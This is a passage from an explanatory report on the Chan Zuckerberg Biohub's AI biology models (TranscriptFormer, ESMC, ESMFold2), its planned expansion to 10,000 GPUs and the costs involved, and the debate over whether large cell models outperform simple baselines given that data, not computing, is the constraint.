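| TF-Metazoa | 112 million | Twelve, from humans to yeast and the malaria parasite | 444 million |

TranscriptFormer can handle a species it wasn't trained on because it represents each gene by the protein the gene encodes. An older protein model, ESM-2, turns the protein's sequence into a list of numbers, and similar proteins get similar lists. TranscriptFormer can therefore apply what it has learned about a human gene to a related gene in a marmoset. The seven extra species in TF-Metazoa add only about 2 million cells, so they increase the variety of the training data much more than its size.

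In their preprint, *A Cross-Species Generative Cell Atlas Across 1.5 Billion Years of Evolution*, Pearce and colleagues report that TranscriptFormer classified cell types better than previous models and performed well even across species separated by more than 685 million years of evolution. According to Biohub's *TranscriptFormer*, the model also outperformed the comparison models at identifying lung cells infected with the virus that causes COVID-19, without any training on that disease.

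TF-Sapiens did worse than a simple method called scTOP in an outside test. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026) compared methods for transferring the names of testis cell types from one mammal to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, scTOP averaged 0.679 and TF-Sapiens 0.515. TF-Sapiens was trained only on human data, so the test does not show how the versions trained on several species would have done.

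TranscriptFormer also lacks an important part of a virtual cell. Helical's *Model Card for TranscriptFormer* warns that the model is not specialized for predicting, without further training, how a cell responds to a change. The model also has no unified way of handling batch effects, which are differences between datasets caused by how laboratories took the measurements.

Pearce and colleagues list the hardware needed to run the model but not the machines that trained it. As a rough estimate, one pass through the data for TF-Metazoa takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, assuming that each of the 112 million cells contributes 2,000 genes and that training takes six operations per weight and token. At 40 percent utilization, 96 GPUs could do that in under four and a half hours, and the whole cluster in about 25 minutes. Real training takes several passes, and developers usually try many designs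 before the final run. Even so, one model of this size does not need a thousand GPUs, so CZI's priority for virtual cells fits poorly with its 96-GPU minimum unless applicants planned much larger models.

Running TranscriptFormer takes much less computing power than training it. Pearce and colleagues recommend a single A100, but a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory is enough if it processes only a few cells at a time. CZI released the weights under the MIT license, so biologists can use the model without applying for access. This fulfills CZI's 2023 promise of open access, at least for this model.

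### The protein models

On May 27, 2026, Biohub (2026) published its largest release so far, which includes ESMC, a model that learns from protein sequences; ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures and how proteins fit together; and the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion protein sequences with 1.1 billion predicted structures.

ESMC learns by predicting missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Its developers trained it on about 2.8 billion sequences, many of them metagenomic, or read from the mixed DNA in samples of soil, seawater and other environments. Biohub's *ESMC 6B* reports that the largest version has 6 billion weights and took 2.37 × 10²³ operations to train, about a fifth as many as ESM3. At 40 percent utilization, CZI's cluster could do that training in about a week, and a team with 96 GPUs would need about ten weeks. Protein models like this therefore suit the 96-GPU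 minimum much better than TranscriptFormer does.

However, ESMC was probably not trained on CZI's cluster. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* reports that Alex Rives, now Biohub's head of science, and his team unveiled the language model in 2024. They were then at EvolutionaryScale and joined Biohub only in November 2025. They may have trained ESMFold2 or computed the atlas on Biohub's machines after that, but Biohub's announcement does not name the hardware used for either.

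ESMFold2 feeds ESMC's representation of a protein into a second network that predicts the position of each atom. Older methods usually start by collecting related sequences from many species. ESMFold2 can skip that step, which makes it about ten times faster, according to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*.

Biohub also reports that ESMFold2 matches or beats AlphaFold3 on several tests. One measures how often a model correctly predicts how an antibody attaches to its target. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, ESMFold2 succeeded in 50 percent of cases without related sequences and 53 percent with them, compared with 47 percent for AlphaFold3 with them. The margins of error were about two points, so the lead without related sequences is small, and the gain in speed may matter more to users.

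The laboratory results are stronger evidence. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins that would attach to five targets important in cancer or immunology, then made and tested them. Depending on the target, 36 to 88 percent of the small designed proteins worked, as did 15 to 29 percent of the designs derived from antibodies. Designs for one target, PD-L1, restored signaling in immune cells by blocking a pathway that approved cancer drugs also block. Attaching to a target in a laboratory is an early step in developing a drug.

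Outside scientists quoted in the news article, republished in Scientific American, were impressed but had reservations. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wanted to know how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from those already known. His team had found that the first ESMFold was not especially good at unusual structures, particularly in metagenomic data. Most of the atlas comes from such data, so its most novel predictions may be the least reliable. Christine Orengo of University College London said researchers would first have to evaluate the predictions.

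Sergey Ovchinnikov of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the results for interacting proteins impressive but not very surprising. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, had reported large gains with a private model earlier that year. Biohub had not compared ESMFold2 directly with some strong open models. Ovchinnikov saw the atlas as a supplement to AlphaFold's database. But he expected ESMFold2 to be widely used, because it is fully open and companies can use it without restriction.

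That openness limits what Biohub can do to prevent misuse. Its safety team assessed the models before release, and its website restricts work on the sequences of controlled pathogens and toxins, though legitimate researchers can request more access. But anyone can download the weights of ESMC and ESMFold2 and run the models elsewhere without the website's restrictions.

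## The plan for 10,000 GPUs, and whether computing is what biology lacks

On November 6, 2025, Biohub announced that it was expanding its computing tenfold, to 10,000 GPUs by 2028. It also announced that EvolutionaryScale's team would join and that the company's co-founder, the computer scientist Alex Rives, would become Biohub's head of science. Zuckerberg told Latent Space that having "the AI person" run the whole program showed how fundamental he and Chan expected AI to be. In a note that month, Zuckerberg and Chan promised Biohub "the vast majority of our resources".

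The 10,000 GPUs were a target. Biohub wrote in *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology* that its capacity "will grow" to that number, and Chan said in a podcast interview released the same day that the existing cluster had about 1,000 GPUs. Latent Space wrote in the subtitle of its article that CZI had already "established the first 10,000 GPU cluster for bio research", although the article itself describes a plan.

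Biohub did not say in its announcement which chips it would use, who would supply them or where they would run. It promised to share data and models with outside scientists but did not mention sharing GPU time. It is unclear how far the expansion had progressed by late 2026. By then Biohub was using GPUs from several cloud companies as well as its own, so the 10,000 may end up in several places. They could then serve many projects at once but could not all work together efficiently on a single model.

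Nine days before the announcement, CZI expanded a collaboration with NVIDIA. Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *CZI and NVIDIA accelerate virtual cell model development for scientific discovery* (2025) doesn't mention a purchase or a number of GPUs. The partners planned to speed up processing of petabytes of data, covering billions of cell observations, and to develop larger models. CZI also added some of NVIDIA's models to its virtual cells platform. CZI already described producing and standardizing large datasets as a bottleneck for AI in science.

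### How much computing 10,000 GPUs would provide

The number of GPUs is a poor measure of computing power because each generation of chips is faster than the last. Ten thousand H100s at 40 percent utilization would do about 3.4 × 10²³ operations a day, enough to train ESM3 in just over three days. Ten thousand Blackwells, more than twice as fast in the same number format, would take about a day and a half. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes Equinox, a planned system of 10,000 Blackwells expected to be delivered in 2026.

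If Biohub kept its 1,024 H100s and added Blackwells to reach 10,000 GPUs, it would have more than 18 times its 2025 computing power. Adding about 4,600 Blackwells would be enough for a tenfold increase. By 2028 the H100 will have been on sale for six years, so Biohub will probably buy or rent mostly newer chips.

Announced speeds can mislead even more than GPU counts. According to 3DTested, Equinox and a larger system at Argonne will together reach 2,200 exaFLOPS with about 110,000 Blackwells. That is 20 petaFLOPS (20 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) per chip, 20 times the H100's speed in BF16, but the figure is for 4-bit numbers, which are much faster to multiply and too imprecise for most training computation. *Lilly says it's building pharma's most powerful AI supercomputer with Nvidia* (Buntz, 2025) gives a total that works out to about 9 petaFLOPS for each of Eli Lilly's Blackwell Ultras.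 The Ultra is the later chip, so the lower figure probably reflects a different number format.

### What it would cost

Running 10,000 GPUs all year would provide about 88 million GPU-hours, compared with 9 million for the existing cluster. Biohub's rental rate is not public, but the price of the chips gives a rough lower limit on the cost. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated the price at $30,000 to $40,000 per Blackwell, according to Particle News, which cites Forbes, so 10,000 would cost $300 million to $400 million. A $35,000 chip that runs continuously for four years costs about $1 an hour.

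That leaves out servers, networking, buildings, staff, electricity and any profit for a cloud company. Electricity is one of the smaller items. Argonne's larger system will draw 200 megawatts for about 100,000 GPUs, or 2 kilowatts each. If power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds 20 cents per GPU-hour. The higher rates in the table are illustrations, not quoted prices. The last column uses Biohub's budget of about $1 billion a year, as reported by Latent Space.

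| Cost per GPU-hour | 1,024 GPUs for a year | 10,000 GPUs for a year | Cost of 10,000 as a share of Biohub's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (roughly the chip alone) | $9 million | $88 million | 9% |
| $2 | $18 million | $175 million | 18% |
| $3 | $27 million | $263 million | 26% |
| $4 | $36 million | $350 million | 35% |

The existing cluster is therefore a small expense for Biohub, while the larger one could take a fifth of its budget or more. Chan called computing "new lab space" on the podcast of the venture capital firm a16z, according to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg says researchers at his philanthropy don't want more lab space*. She said it was "much more expensive than wet lab space", meaning laboratories where scientists handle cells and chemicals, but did not give figures. At $2 an hour per GPU, a server with eight GPUs costs about $140,000 a year.

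Zuckerberg said in the same interview that Biohub's researchers did not want more employees or space and that "they just want GPUs". That is good evidence of demand inside Biohub, but it comes from the researchers' employer. The researchers also have laboratories and colleagues already, and presumably do not pay for GPU time from their own grants. Whether more computing would produce better biology is a separate question, and the answer is different for proteins and cells.

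### Proteins: bigger models have helped

The best evidence for more computing comes from the ESM protein models. Their developers train ESMC only on protein sequences, not shapes. They then test how much it has learned about shape by using a simple statistical method to extract its predictions of which amino acids touch in the folded protein. For a protein of 300 amino acids, they take the 300 most confident predictions and count how many are right.

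Biohub reports that this score rose predictably with the amount of computing used in training, across several orders of magnitude and up to ESMC's largest version. Its researchers could forecast the large models' scores from small experiments, so anyone deciding whether to buy more GPUs can estimate the benefit first. Latent Space's *ESM* also describes the models' ability to represent structure and function as scaling predictably with computing.

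The improvement came from better data and methods as well as size. ESMC's version with 600 million parameters rivals the older ESM-2 version with 3 billion. Bigger models help when they have enough data to learn from, and protein researchers had billions of sequences.

### Cells: simple methods have been hard to beat

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested whether deep-learning models could predict the effects of gene changes that were not in their training data, a central task for a virtual cell. It compared seven models with deliberately crude methods. Five were single-cell foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), which developers train on millions of cells and then adapt to particular tasks. The other two were GEARS and CPA.

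One test used an experiment in which scientists had increased the activity of 100 genes separately, and of 124 pairs of genes together, in a line of human cancer cells. The models learned from all 100 single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs. The crude method simply added the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale:

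predicted activity = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − activity with neither changed

For example, if changing A doubles the activity of a third gene and changing B quadruples it, the method predicts an eightfold increase from changing both. It uses no data on pairs. Yet all seven models made substantially larger errors than this method, measured across the 1,000 most active genes.

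Biologists are often most interested in the exceptions, where two changes together have an effect that their separate effects would not suggest. The researchers found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 possibilities. None of the models was better at finding them than a method that always predicted no change from an untreated cell. That method did surprisingly well because it usually predicted less than the sum of the two effects, and in most real interactions the combined effect was also less than that sum.

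Another test asked for the effects of changing single genes that were absent from the training data. Here the competitor was a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Y is the table of gene activity after each change, and b is each gene's average activity across the training experiments. G holds ten numbers for each gene, P holds ten numbers for each change, and W is a 10-by-10 table that links them. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat this method, or even b alone, which gives the same prediction for every change.

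The most useful result for Biohub is that the kind of data mattered. The researchers' linear model gained little from what scGPT and scFoundation had learned about genes from large cell atlases, but it consistently beat everything else when given information from experiments that changed genes in a different cell line. CELLxGENE mostly describes cells as they are, so training longer on it may not teach a model much about what happens when a cell is changed.

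The study used only four datasets, all from lab-grown cell lines, and did not include TranscriptFormer. The researchers did ask the models' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely.

### The argument over how to score the models

Critics replied that the problem lay in how the predictions were scored. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues examined 13 scoring methods on 14 datasets. They argued that a good score should clearly separate an excellent prediction from a useless one, and found that several common scores often didn't. Most genes barely respond to any given change, so an average over all genes can hide accurate predictions for the few that do. On better-calibrated scores, which rely on rankings or give more weight to the genes that respond, deep-learning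 models beat the average and the linear model, and in some cases they also beat the sum of separate effects.

But a different correction can make the models look worse. Cells with an altered gene often differ from untreated cells in ways that depend little on which gene was altered. A model can therefore score well by learning what altered cells have in common. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with simple averages on ten datasets and found that the averages did about as well.

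Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze responded to Miller's group in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (2025) by listing drawbacks of every common score. For instance, scoring only the genes that respond most leaves out all the genes a model should have predicted would not change. They also suggested predicting things biologists care about more directly, such as how fast cells multiply or whether immune cells become exhausted.

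Newer work has not shown that large models are better. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six prediction models and three simple baselines on data from seven studies. The complex models did not consistently beat the simple ones on broad trends, and all of them struggled with detail. In one test on cells from unfamiliar donors, every method's predicted changes correlated above 0.9 with the real ones, but the methods identified only about 17 or 18 of the 50 most affected genes. For new pairs of genes, every method averaged fewer than 10 of the 50, even when both genes had appeared in its training data.

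The results for drugs show why a single score is not enough. CPA and one of the baselines correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall about 81 percent of the time, but they predicted changes less than a third of the real size. Another baseline got the overall size nearly right but the direction right only 49 percent of the time. Because each was far off on either size or direction, none of the three would be a safe substitute for an experiment.

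In November 2026, *How Far Can Linear Go?* still described a growing body of work that questions these models. It also cited a test of the reverse problem, identifying the gene change that caused a given effect. Drug researchers often face this problem, because they know what a diseased cell looks like and want to find what would change it. In that test, GEARS, scGPT and a third model did little better than chance in an unfamiliar cell line.

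Large models may still succeed. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out", and *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* treats the negative results as evidence that size and pretraining are not enough by themselves. That seems right. For this task, there is strong evidence against spending on computing alone, but the evidence against large cell models in general is much weaker.

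### When more GPUs would start to matter

Data limits today's cell models more than computing does. In Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* (2026), Rives said that most current datasets cover about a billion cells and that he hoped to get at least ten times as many. Under the same assumptions as before, the existing cluster would take about a day and a half to make one pass through 10 billion cells with a model the size of TF-Metazoa. A model ten times larger would take 15 days on the existing cluster, or a day and a half on ten thousand H100s.

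The existing cluster could handle a much larger model of gene activity than CZI has released, although developers would want to try many versions, which would take more computing. Other work could use the extra GPUs sooner. Microscope images are far larger than tables of gene activity, and Biohub also needs computing to run its finished models for work such as its protein atlas.

Zuckerberg has since put more emphasis on data. In *Biohub* (2026), a June interview with the podcast No Priors, he acknowledged that computing clusters are expensive but said that "the data is even more of a constraint". He said biological models are smaller than language models because there is less data to train them on. This weakens the case for treating computing as the main shortage, though it is consistent with his remark about researchers wanting GPUs, since a laboratory can be short of both.

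Laboratory testing could become another limit. Developers can quickly check a language model against tens of thousands of questions, but checking a new prediction about a cell may require an experiment. When Latent Space asked whether this would hold Biohub back, Chan said she did not know yet. She said laboratories can run many tests in parallel, but not easily tens of thousands.

### Biohub's spending on data

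On April 29, 2026, Biohub (2026) launched the Virtual Biology Initiative, a five-year, $500 million program to produce data for predictive models of cells. Of this, $400 million is for Biohub's own data and measurement technology, and $100 million is for work elsewhere. The program averages $100 million a year, which is less than the annual cost of 10,000 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. Biohub also funds laboratory research outside the program, so this does not mean it spends more on computing than on biology.

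Rives told Axios that models become exponentially more useful as their data grows. Biohub's published protein results show steady rather than exponential gains, and they measure the effect of computing as well as data. Researchers can now collect data quickly. Chan told Latent Space that it took about ten years to assemble data on 125 million cells, while Biohub's project to measure a billion was taking months and costing much less.

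On October 7, the initiative grew to $1.8 billion, though less than half of the total was new. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) lists the contributions.

| Contributor | Contribution | New in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million over five years | No, pledged in April |
| US Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years | Yes |
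| US National Institutes of Health | Data from more than $500 million of earlier federal spending | No |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together | Yes |

The new commitments total about $800 million. Part of the Department of Energy's share may be time on equipment it already owns, because its contribution draws on existing supercomputers, microscopes and X-ray facilities. The department's computers could also reduce the number of GPUs Biohub has to supply itself, but the partners have not said how much computing time the initiative will get.

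The plan fits the evidence from the baseline studies fairly well. Its organizers want to measure how cells respond to interventions across many more cell types and conditions. Those measurements would be closer to the data that helped Ahlmann-Eltze's linear model than another atlas of undisturbed cells would be.

Reusing older data will be harder. Mao and colleagues found that adding one dataset to a model's training improved all six of their measures on average, while adding another from the same earlier study made all six worse. When they first adjusted the datasets to match, using untreated cells as a reference, the models predicted the direction of change correctly 61 to 63 percent of the time, up from 57 percent. Biohub's promise to standardize the National Institutes of Health's data is therefore important to the project, even though it adds no new measurements.

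Biohub describes the result as an open resource, but commercial funders will get one year of exclusive access to the data before it becomes public, according to *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026). Rives defended this as a necessary incentive. Meta is one of those funders, so Zuckerberg's company will be able to use data from his philanthropy's initiative a year before most academic scientists can.
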